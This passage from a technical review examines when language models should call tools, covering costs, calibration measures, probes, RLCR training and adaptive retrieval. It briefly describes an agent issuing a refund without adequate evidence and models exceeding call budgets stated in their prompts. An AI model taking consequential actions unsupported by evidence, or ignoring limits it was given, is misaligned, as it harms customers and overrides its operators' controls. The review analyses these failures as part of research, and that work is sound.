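The most visible cost is money. The model's provider charges for the tokens in the call and its result, and some services, such as web search, add a fee. The relevant cost is the difference between answering with the tool and answering without it, which can be negative. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters often used fewer tokens overall when it could run code, because the code replaced long written calculations. A model with four billion parameters sometimes needed several calls, and its average token use rose by up to about 35%.

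*TIDE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models with tools, found that tool calls on mathematical tasks could shorten the reasoning without improving the final answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, tools added the most tokens but improved performance relatively little.

A call also takes time, often more because the model has to generate text than because the tool is slow. In the experiments with code, each program ran in under a second, and most of the delay came from the model generating text. *ToolSpec* (2026) likewise identifies writing the calls as the main bottleneck in its tests. A faster calculator would therefore barely shorten the wait for arithmetic.

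Tools also take up space in the model's context. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 200 to 500 tokens for each tool description. If an application offers 120 tools at 395 tokens each and resends every description on each of 30 turns, the descriptions add up to about 1.42 million tokens. This total is calculated from assumed values. The descriptions use these tokens whether or not the model calls a tool, so they matter when a developer decides which tools to offer. The result of each call adds more text, which the model must process in every later step.

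It is harder to put a price on a loss of privacy. A calculator inside the application sends no data to anyone else, but a web search about a user's symptoms reveals them to the search provider. A developer may reasonably forbid some searches instead of assigning them a cost in dollars.

Some calls also change the outside world. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) separates calls that gather information from "consequential actions", such as issuing a refund. In its example, an agent is about to refund a charge, C2. It should first establish that C2 is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund and has the right amount. Looking up a different charge, C1, doesn't establish this, even if the two amounts match. The refund may still go through and even be correct, but the agent had no adequate evidence for it. The rule (q − p)L > c applies to the look-up, which can make the decision more accurate. The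 refund is the decision itself, and the loss from getting it wrong is part of L. When a mistake is hard to reverse, a look-up with a small c can be very valuable.

### How well models choose

Wu and colleagues tested whether models make calls that help. They gave seven models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.5, six tasks. Three involved web search:

- describing 500 people, places and other entities that appeared in real ChatGPT conversations;
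- answering 500 questions from such conversations;
- answering 314 short factual questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

The other three involved a calculator:

- solving 1,319 word problems with large numbers, from a set called GSM-Hard;
- working out 1,000 products of several numbers with up to four digits each;
- squaring 1,000 numbers of 4 to 40 digits.

Each model first answered without the tool, then had to use it, and then could choose whether to use it. The researchers also calculated a hindsight optimum, which takes the better of the no-tool and always-tool results for each question. They scored calculator answers as right or wrong. For the entity task, GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share that were correct. Three people reviewed a sample of these verdicts and mostly agreed, but the researchers regard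 this as only a limited check.

| Task | Model | No tool | Always tool | Free choice (questions with a call) | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| Entity | gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Entity | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| BFCL | GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 |
| GSM-Hard | GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 |
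| GSM-Hard | Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 (94%) | 0.67 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 (97%) | 0.19 |
| Squares | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 |

When GPT-5.5 chose for itself whether to search on the entity task, it searched for 32% of the entities, close to the 39% that would have been best in hindsight. Yet it did only about as well as when it never searched or always searched.

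Without a search, 350 of gpt-oss-120b's 500 entity descriptions scored below the acceptable level. Searching moved 154 of these into a higher score band and 8 into a lower one. Of the 150 descriptions that were already good, 48 fell into a lower band after a search. Searching was therefore much more useful when the model needed it, but more than half of the needed searches still didn't clearly improve the description.

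Llama 3.2 3B is the clearest case of a model that needs a tool and gains nothing from it. On GSM-Hard it scored 0.18 without a calculator and 0.02 when it could choose whether to use one, because it called the calculator on 97% of the problems. When it had to use the calculator on every problem, it solved 10 problems it had missed on its own and missed 219 it had solved. When it squared long numbers, all 1,000 of its answers were wrong with or without the calculator. Other models got perfect scores with the same calculator, so the fault lay in how Llama wrote its calls or used the results.

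The calculator lowered the GSM-Hard scores of all six open models, though it raised four of them from near zero to at least 0.95 on the squares. In a word problem, a model must work out what to calculate rather than just copy a number into an expression, as it does for a square. The procedure may also have contributed to the lower scores, because the models had to decide on a call before writing their answer and the researchers limited each output to 512 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. The same calculator could help more if models were allowed to reason at length before each call.

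Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help. The answers changed with the wording of the question and did not reliably predict whether the models would call a tool. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes called a tool after reporting that it needed none.

### Why the hindsight optimum is out of reach

The hindsight optimum takes the better of two finished answers, so it reflects luck as well as good judgment. No model has that information when it decides whether to call a tool.

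Suppose a tool is useless, so that a model is right 85% of the time with or without it, and the two attempts are independent. No rule for deciding when to call the tool can raise accuracy above 85%. But if we choose the better attempt in hindsight, we get a wrong answer only when both attempts are wrong, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the hindsight optimum is almost 98%. The apparent room for improvement of 13 percentage points comes entirely from choosing after seeing which attempt was right.

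In general, let z be everything the model can take into account before it calls. The best possible rule picks the option with the higher expected score given z, and

E[max(s<sub>NT</sub>, s<sub>AT</sub>)] ≥ E[max(E[s<sub>NT</sub> | z], E[s<sub>AT</sub> | z])].

The left side is the hindsight optimum, and the right side is the best score a usable rule can reach. They are equal only if z is always enough to tell which answer will be at least as good. So Wu and colleagues describe their optimum as an upper bound, not a deployable policy.

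The gap between GPT-5.5's free-choice score of 0.85 on the entity task and its hindsight optimum of 0.94 therefore reflects both poor decisions and chance. Chance probably matters more for GPT-5.5 than for the open models, because it ran at temperature 1 and they ran at temperature 0. Chance may also account for some of the 48 good descriptions by gpt-oss-120b that got worse, since an unusually high score is likely to be followed by a lower one. Repeating each condition several times and averaging the scores would help separate poor decisions from chance. In ordinary use even a single comparison is impossible because, as Liu, Song and colleagues point out, an agent either makes a call or skips it, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

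### Limited budgets

When a model can afford only some calls, it should save them for the questions where they help most. Wu and colleagues gave the models a total budget of $10,000 for the 500 entities and varied the price of a search, so that the budget covered between 1% and 100% of the questions. The prompt stated the price and the number of calls so far. One version also stated how many calls remained, but in another the model had to work this out.

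The models used their budgets poorly. Most made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still went over the limit. When they had to calculate the remaining calls themselves, none kept its use under control. Stating the price didn't reliably improve their choices. Some models could pick the most valuable search under the tightest budgets, but their choices got worse as they were allowed more calls.

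This comparison is partly unfair to the models. They received the questions one at a time, without information about whether a more valuable search would come up later, and the researchers counted only the first calls that fitted the budget. The ideal allocation drew on the results for all 500 questions. Exceeding a limit stated in the prompt is a clearer failure, and the surrounding software can prevent it by refusing further calls.

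### Why need is easier to predict than benefit

Wu and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict need or benefit before the model makes any call. They measured the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For gpt-oss-120b on the entity task, the need probe reached 0.78 and the benefit probe 0.69. Adding a description of the search tool lowered the benefit probe's score to 0.67. Across six models and three search tasks, the need probe scored higher than the basic benefit probe in 13 of 18 comparisons.

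Need depends only on the model and the question, and the model's activations contain information about both. Benefit also depends on the tool's output and on the model's skill in using that output. The activations for the question "Sky Blue" may show that the model knows about the color, but neither they nor a general description of a search engine can show that the search will return pages about football.

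Predicting need can still improve decisions. When Mistral Small could choose freely on the entity task, it never searched and scored 0.70. When the need probe controlled its searches, it searched for 73% of the entities and scored 0.79. But the same approach fails when a model can't use the tool. On GSM-Hard, the probe raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 0.02 to 0.10, still below the 0.18 it scored without a calculator. The probe correctly identified many problems that Llama couldn't solve, but giving it a calculator didn't help because it couldn't use one.

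### Should a model call a tool only when it has to?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose a standard based mainly on need. Their position paper, *Agent Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary*, argues that an agent should call a tool only if it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning about the information it already has. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), which restates this criterion, calls the two ways of violating it "tool bypass" (tool underuse) and "over-delegation" (tool overuse).

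The argument starts from the idea that reasoning and tool calls both reduce uncertainty. Reasoning rearranges information the model already has, while a tool call brings in new information or changes something outside the model. This describes a search well but a calculator less well, because an arithmetic answer such as 30,790,264 already follows from the question. A calculator helps because it makes fewer arithmetic mistakes than the model.

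Wang and colleagues next assume that each model can reliably complete a different set of tasks alone, so no single policy suits every model. The results of Cheng and colleagues support this. Since a model cannot observe the limits of its set directly, it must estimate its chance of success, p. It continues reasoning if p is at least a threshold α and calls a tool otherwise.

The expected-value rule can also be written as a threshold on p, with the model answering directly when p ≥ q − c/L. The two rules therefore agree if α = q − c/L. In the earlier example, the right threshold is 0.988 when an error costs $1 and 0.79 when it costs $0.01. A threshold chosen without regard to q can reduce accuracy. Llama's 18% success rate on GSM-Hard is below any sensible standard of reliability, so a threshold rule would have it call the calculator, which lowers its success rate further.

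Another premise is that every task requires a minimum of "epistemic effort", which a model can divide between reasoning and tools but cannot eliminate. Wang and colleagues define this minimum as the lowest total effort of any successful strategy, so by definition no successful strategy takes less. This does not favor reasoning over tools. The lowest-effort strategy may well include a calculator, since a call takes a few dozen tokens and the models Kreitner and colleagues tested wrote thousands for one calculation.

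The strongest reason to limit tool calls is their possible effect on learning. If training rewards only right answers and a tool reliably supplies them, the model gets little practice in solving problems itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that its own reasoning will stagnate on tasks it always hands to a tool. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. The argument also applies only to training. A deployed model with fixed parameters learns nothing lasting from multiplying 4,817 by 6,392 unaided, so skipping the calculator risks an error with no long-term benefit.

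The two approaches can give different answers when a mistake is expensive. Suppose a model gets a product right 98% of the time, and a company will put the number on an invoice, where a mistake costs $500. With a calculator, the model is right 99.9% of the time, and the call costs $0.002. The call avoids an expected loss of 0.019 × $500 = $9.50, so it is clearly worth making. But if "reliable" means right at least 95% of the time, the call is unnecessary by the standard of Wang and colleagues, because the model can do the task alone. The call would probably also count as unnecessary under the ten-run test of Cheng and colleagues, since a model with 98% accuracy has an 82% chance of getting ten answers right in a row. An evaluator who checked afterwards would count the call as tool overuse in 98 cases out of 100, although the decision to make it was sound.

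Wang and colleagues explicitly allow α to vary with "risk tolerance", so they could raise it to 0.999 for the invoice and get the right decision. But the call would then be necessary because an error is expensive, not because of a limit on what the model can work out, and their standard would become a version of the expected-value rule. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing whether the agent's evidence is ready for the particular decision it has to make. A product the model calculates unaided may be good enough for a rough estimate but not for an invoice. Wang and colleagues recommend their standard mainly where the aim is to develop a model's own reasoning, whereas a company sending an invoice needs a correct number.

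## Measuring whether a model knows how reliable it is

The rule for a single tool call compares p, the model's chance of being right on its own, with its chance of being right with the tool. The model has to estimate p for each question. The estimate is useful only if it is lower for questions the model would get wrong, and the most common measure of confidence doesn't test this.

### Calibration and discrimination

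A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right. In general,

P(right | c = v) = v for every v,

where c is the model's confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. An evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

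ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|,

where n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin b. The Brier score works on single answers instead. It is the average of (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures.

Suppose a model multiplies ten pairs of numbers, gets seven products right and gives 70% as its confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. But its confidence doesn't show which three products need the calculator, so under the rule for tool calls it would use the calculator for all ten or for none. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence.

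This model lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table compares three models that each get the same seven products right.

| Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
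|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.019 | 1 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |

The model in the second row has a worse ECE than the model in the first row but is far more useful. If it calls the calculator whenever its confidence is below 80%, it makes exactly the three calls it needs. The model in the third row separates its right answers from its wrong ones just as well, but with the same threshold it would never call the calculator. A developer with some examples marked right or wrong could fix this by raising the threshold to 98.5%. No threshold can help the model in the first row, so poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination.

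The Brier score reflects both properties. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected squared error of a confidence c is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The second term is zero when c = p, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The first term is 0.21 when p is 0.7, and it shrinks only if the model can distinguish easier questions from harder ones.

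### Four sources of confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a percentage. This takes a few tokens and works with any model. But the percentage is generated text and may not reflect the calculation behind the answer, just as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 did not reflect how it had added them. Wang, Luo and colleagues had three small models answer each problem in a mathematics set ten times. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

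Token probabilities are a second source, which the system computes anyway, although some providers don't disclose them. If a model answers a multiplication problem with only the product, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the chance that it would write the same text again at temperature 1. This measures consistency, so a model that regularly drops the same carry can assign a high probability to a wrong digit. A model may also split its probability between several ways of writing one answer, such as 30,790,264 and 30790264, a problem that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) raise in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*.

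After a chain of thought, the final answer usually repeats a result from the working, so the model assigns its tokens a probability close to 1 whether or not the result is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that the average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.52 on mathematics, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that a higher answer probability predicted right answers from Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, but wrong answers with it switched on. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports much better calibration when the confidence estimate uses the whole response. Token probabilities tended to rise during responses that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one.

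A third method samples several answers and measures how often they agree. Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, so the method makes little sense for deciding whether to use a calculator, since calling the calculator would take less compute than sampling. It is more practical when the tool is expensive or when researchers need labels for training.

Repeated samples can also agree on the same wrong product. If a model always carries 12 instead of 13 in the running example, every sample will be 30,780,264 and the agreement will be 100%. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when 15 samples all match the wrong answer the model gives at temperature 0. According to Althoubi, a detector based on agreement had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors where the samples differed, but 0.46 for self-consistent errors, which is worse than chance.

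Althoubi tested whether written reasoning makes this problem worse. Two Qwen3 models answered each question in five benchmarks eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

C = Σ<sub>a</sub> n<sub>a</sub>(n<sub>a</sub> − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong answers and n<sub>a</sub> the number that give the particular value a. If four out of five wrong products are 30,780,264, then C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-8B, it went from 0.38 to 0.51 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and from 0.14 to 0.26 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On four-option science questions it went from 0.65 to 0.77. Wrong answers coincide less when the answer can be any number, which favors agreement as a signal in arithmetic. However, multiplication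 errors are often off by one in a single digit, so they may coincide more often than the number of possible answers suggests.

Reasoning also prevents many errors. On average, it cut the share of questions that the two models got wrong more than half the time from 36.9% to 13.6%. This may explain the results of *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models on questions about images. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons but usually made the calibration of token probabilities worse. A model's agreement rate can therefore be well calibrated overall even if agreement can't detect some of the model's errors.

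Probes, the fourth source, read confidence from the model's internal activations. They take almost no computing time once trained, but they require access to those activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested probes on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it did three-digit additions. The probes used activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, most of them detected errors with over 90% accuracy. Other probes could often read the first digit of the true sum even when the model was about to write a different digit. This suggests that the model had partial information about the right answer but did not use it. The error probes also worked on addition steps in word problems, with over 80% accuracy.

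These probes checked only the first digit, where the model made most of its mistakes on these sums. A probe of this kind would miss the error in 30,780,264, whose first digit is right. Testing on equal numbers of right and wrong answers also makes the task look easier than it would be in ordinary use. If ten answers in 1,000 are wrong and a probe classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it will flag nine or ten of the wrong answers and about 50 of the right ones. Those 50 unnecessary tool calls would matter little with a calculator but might not be worth the money with a paid search.

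Probes also transfer poorly to new subjects. Damani and colleagues trained one on the activations of a model that had learned to solve mathematics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.65 on mathematics and 0.53 on other subjects.

The best source of a confidence estimate also depends on when the model has to decide. Agreement between repeated answers and answer probabilities require the model to attempt an answer first, while a probe or a stated percentage can be used before it starts. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before and after reasoning as separate estimates because the later one can draw on the reasoning. Comparisons between sources have reached different conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the source that looks best can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. A source that scores better may still change few decisions.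 Althoubi tried 280 combinations of model, benchmark and method for weighting repeated answers by confidence, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

### From GPT-3 to tool-using models

Lin and colleagues were the first to train a model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They divided 21 kinds of arithmetic task into smaller groups, for example by number of digits, and measured the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each group. They then trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions to state that accuracy as its confidence. If it got 30% of a group right, they trained it to state 30% for every question in that group.

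The researchers tested GPT-3 on two sets of questions that differed in kind from the training questions. Questions in one set had several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and those in the other involved multiplication and division. The researchers compared GPT-3's stated confidence with the probability of its answer tokens and with a constant confidence level fitted to the training questions.

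| Source of confidence | Brier score, several right answers | Calibration error, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division | Calibration error, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer tokens | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant guess | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence clearly did best on questions with several right answers, where the probability of any one answer is a poor measure of confidence. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant guess, and token probabilities had a better Brier score than either. GPT-3 answered these questions without written steps, so its answer probabilities could still reflect uncertainty about the calculation. The training labels may also have made the stated percentages less accurate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge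 that the method might assign low confidence to 10 × 10 = 100 because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. The method didn't teach GPT-3 to distinguish easy from hard questions of the same kind, which a model must do to decide when to call a tool.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model gives that an answer it has proposed is right. In tests on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) was well calibrated on a mix of tasks that included arithmetic when the prompt contained some solved examples. The estimates improved when the model was also shown several of its other answers to the same question.

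P(IK), the probability that "I know", is closer to the p in the tool rule because the model gives it before proposing an answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained an added output to predict the share of a model's sampled answers that would be right. When they trained it only on trivia, it still helped separate arithmetic and programming questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a document relevant to the question. The researchers point out that such a predictor may learn which questions are hard in general instead of which ones a particular model can answer. When they compared two models of similar ability, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

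ProbeCal, the method in *Uncertainty Calibration for Tool-Using Language Agents* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024), trains a small network on a model's internal representations to predict whether a prompt or a program will lead to the right answer. In one example, a model has to find the product of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 9. It writes two programs, one right and one wrong, which have similar token probabilities because their wording is similar.

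When CodeLlama 7B, a code-writing model, answered questions about tables, ProbeCal had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.035, compared with 0.163 for token probabilities. Using ProbeCal to choose prompts raised accuracy from 30.9% to 40.1% when the model wrote a single program. The gains were smaller on algebra problems, where ECE fell from 0.048 to 0.026 and accuracy rose from 17.7% to 19.6%. Methods that treat every program as certain to be right had much higher ECEs, such as 0.690, but those figures are just their error rates. ProbeCal helps a model choose between prompts and programs once it has decided to write code, but it doesn't estimate whether the model could have answered alone.

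### Confidence in reasoning models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, using an analysis registered in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, of which they solved 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

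One test varied difficulty directly by asking models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then estimate the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US mortality tables supplied the true chance. For guesses within 1 year, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, the five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

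The researchers favor a statistical explanation. If confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. They didn't test arithmetic, but the same pattern there would lead models to skip the calculator when multiplying long numbers and use it needlessly for short ones.

Some newer models are much better calibrated when they are most confident. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. At the highest confidence level, most of the models badly overestimated their accuracy, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for Gemini 3.1 (0.12), Claude 4.5 Opus (0.05) and GPT-5.2 (0.008).

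There is less evidence about the strongest models on plain arithmetic. *DirEAG* (2026), which combines stated confidences from several answers to mathematical word problems, used mid-sized models because the strongest ones may make too few errors on standard tests to measure. Most of the detailed results on mathematics come from models with seven or eight billion parameters.

### Does grading reward guessing?

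*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to the way developers test models. On most benchmarks, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that has probability p of being right averages p points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing scores better whenever p is above zero, so developers who select and train models for high scores will favor models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

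They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is right 85% of the time would expect to lose half a point by answering, so it should admit uncertainty. If a calculator raises its accuracy to 99%, it can expect to gain 0.9 points.

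This argument explains why a model would guess instead of abstaining, but not why it would skip an available calculator. If calling a tool carries no penalty and makes a right answer more likely, right-or-wrong grading favors the call. Such grading also doesn't reward overstated confidence. A model could guess and report only a 30% chance of being right without losing points, because the grade depends only on the answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for correctness alone as indifferent to confidence, so it doesn't correct overconfidence.

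Something else must therefore raise stated confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about guessing but adds other causes, including training on human ratings that favor confident answers. The results of Michael and colleagues are also hard to explain by an incentive to bluff alone, because the models were underconfident on easy questions.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors arise before any such grading, while a model is learning to imitate text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because it can't work them out from anything else in the text. Multiplication is different because it follows rules that a model can learn. The closest case in their paper is counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while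 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues note that a web search may not help with such miscalculations.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues instead had the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtracted the squared error from the reward:

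R = z − (c − z)².

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. One might expect a model to exploit this reward by giving answers that are sure to be wrong with a confidence of 0%, which would make it perfectly calibrated. For an answer with a probability p of being right, however, the expected reward works out to

p² − (c − p)².

The best confidence c to state is p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with accuracy. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0, which is less than any honest answer with some chance of being right. This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would earn more by giving the answer that is certain to be wrong.

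The incentive to report confidence honestly is fairly weak near certainty. A model that is right 85% of the time scores 0.7225 on average if it states 85% confidence and 0.70 if it states 100%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three mathematics benchmarks. They also trained a second large model as a classifier to judge the first model's answers.

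| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Reward for right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after training on example analyses | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

The model trained only for right answers had an error rate of 27% and an ECE of 0.26, about what it would get by stating nearly 100% confidence every time. Its confidence didn't help identify its errors. RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination while barely reducing accuracy. The version that first learned from 500 example analyses of uncertainty matched the classifier without needing a second model, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. Calibration on other subjects also remained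 poor, with an ECE of 0.25 for plain RLCR. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise reports that after calibration training, most of a model's errors came with low confidence. A model with a calculator can avoid such errors by calling it when confidence is low.

Wang, Luo and colleagues argue that RLCR can learn only from confidence values that the model tries, because the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model uses it. A model that almost always states 95% gets little signal for 40%, even when 40% would earn more reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise during training. In their final comparison on eight mathematics tests, however, AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR and 0.72 before any training. The trained model still adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics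 test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to teach the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 80% of the time, its right answers get 90% and its wrong ones 40%. The training set contains the same number of examples for each confidence value. With this preparation, RLCR's ECE on the mathematics tests fell from 0.145 to 0.086, its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%.

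Fan and colleagues object to stating confidence as text. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and computes confidence as P(H)/(P(H) + P(L)), which can be any value between 0 and 1. On mathematics, CREDO offered 372 usable thresholds for deciding which answers to trust, compared with 15 for RLCR. Fine distinctions matter for tool calls because a model that states only round numbers such as 90%, 95% and 100% can't precisely apply a threshold like the 0.988 in the earlier example of a one-dollar error.

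It is unclear whether RLCR's calibration term reduces accuracy. In the same experiments, RLCR scored 68.2% on mathematics and 55.3% on code, against 70.6% and 58.1% for ordinary training, but both gaps are under two standard errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues found RLCR slightly more accurate than ordinary training on mathematics. Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their reward loses no accuracy, but their proof doesn't guarantee that a limited amount of training will produce that model.

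## Retrieval, faulty tools and conflicting answers

The rule for tool calls depends on both p, the model's chance of being right alone, and q, its chance of being right with the tool. For a simple multiplication with a working calculator, q is close to 1. For a search, q is often much lower, and even a calculator can break, so the model also has to decide what to do with the result.

Factual questions also make p harder to judge. The length of the numbers in 4,817 × 6,392 is a crude sign of difficulty, but a developer could use it to send every product above a certain size to a calculator. A question about who directed a film, however, looks much the same whether the film is famous or almost forgotten.

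### Deciding when to search

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the popularity of a question's subject as a measure of difficulty, like the number of digits in arithmetic. They generated about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Ten models answered from memory. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost all of the 16 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and directors. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right and a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters got 16%, so extra size had mostly improved knowledge of well-known subjects.

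The researchers then gave GPT-3 the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph with each question. This corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of questions but made a right answer wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the corrected questions and only 14% of the newly wrong ones, so most of the new errors came from poor search results. The researchers' method, Adaptive Retrieval, searches only when the subject's popularity is below a threshold, which they set separately for each kind of fact. The best version got 46.5% right, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all questions alike.

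Popularity can be measured without access to the model, but it describes the subject of a question rather than the fact being asked for. A model may know a famous person's job but not their father's name. It may also guess an obscure town's country from the town's name, and popularity made little difference for questions about countries.

Later methods took the signal from the model itself. FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, drafts the next sentence without searching and keeps it if

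P(w) ≥ θ for every token w in the draft,

where θ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If any token falls below θ, the system searches and writes the sentence again with the results in view. The draft serves as the search query, which is risky when it contains a mistake. In the researchers' example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. A search for the whole sentence could return pages about the wrong university, so FLARE either removes the uncertain words or turns them into a question about which university he attended.

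Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to generate special tokens that signal whether a search is needed, whether a retrieved passage is relevant, and whether the passage supports what the model has written. The last two let the model reject a search result after seeing it.

### Which signals still help

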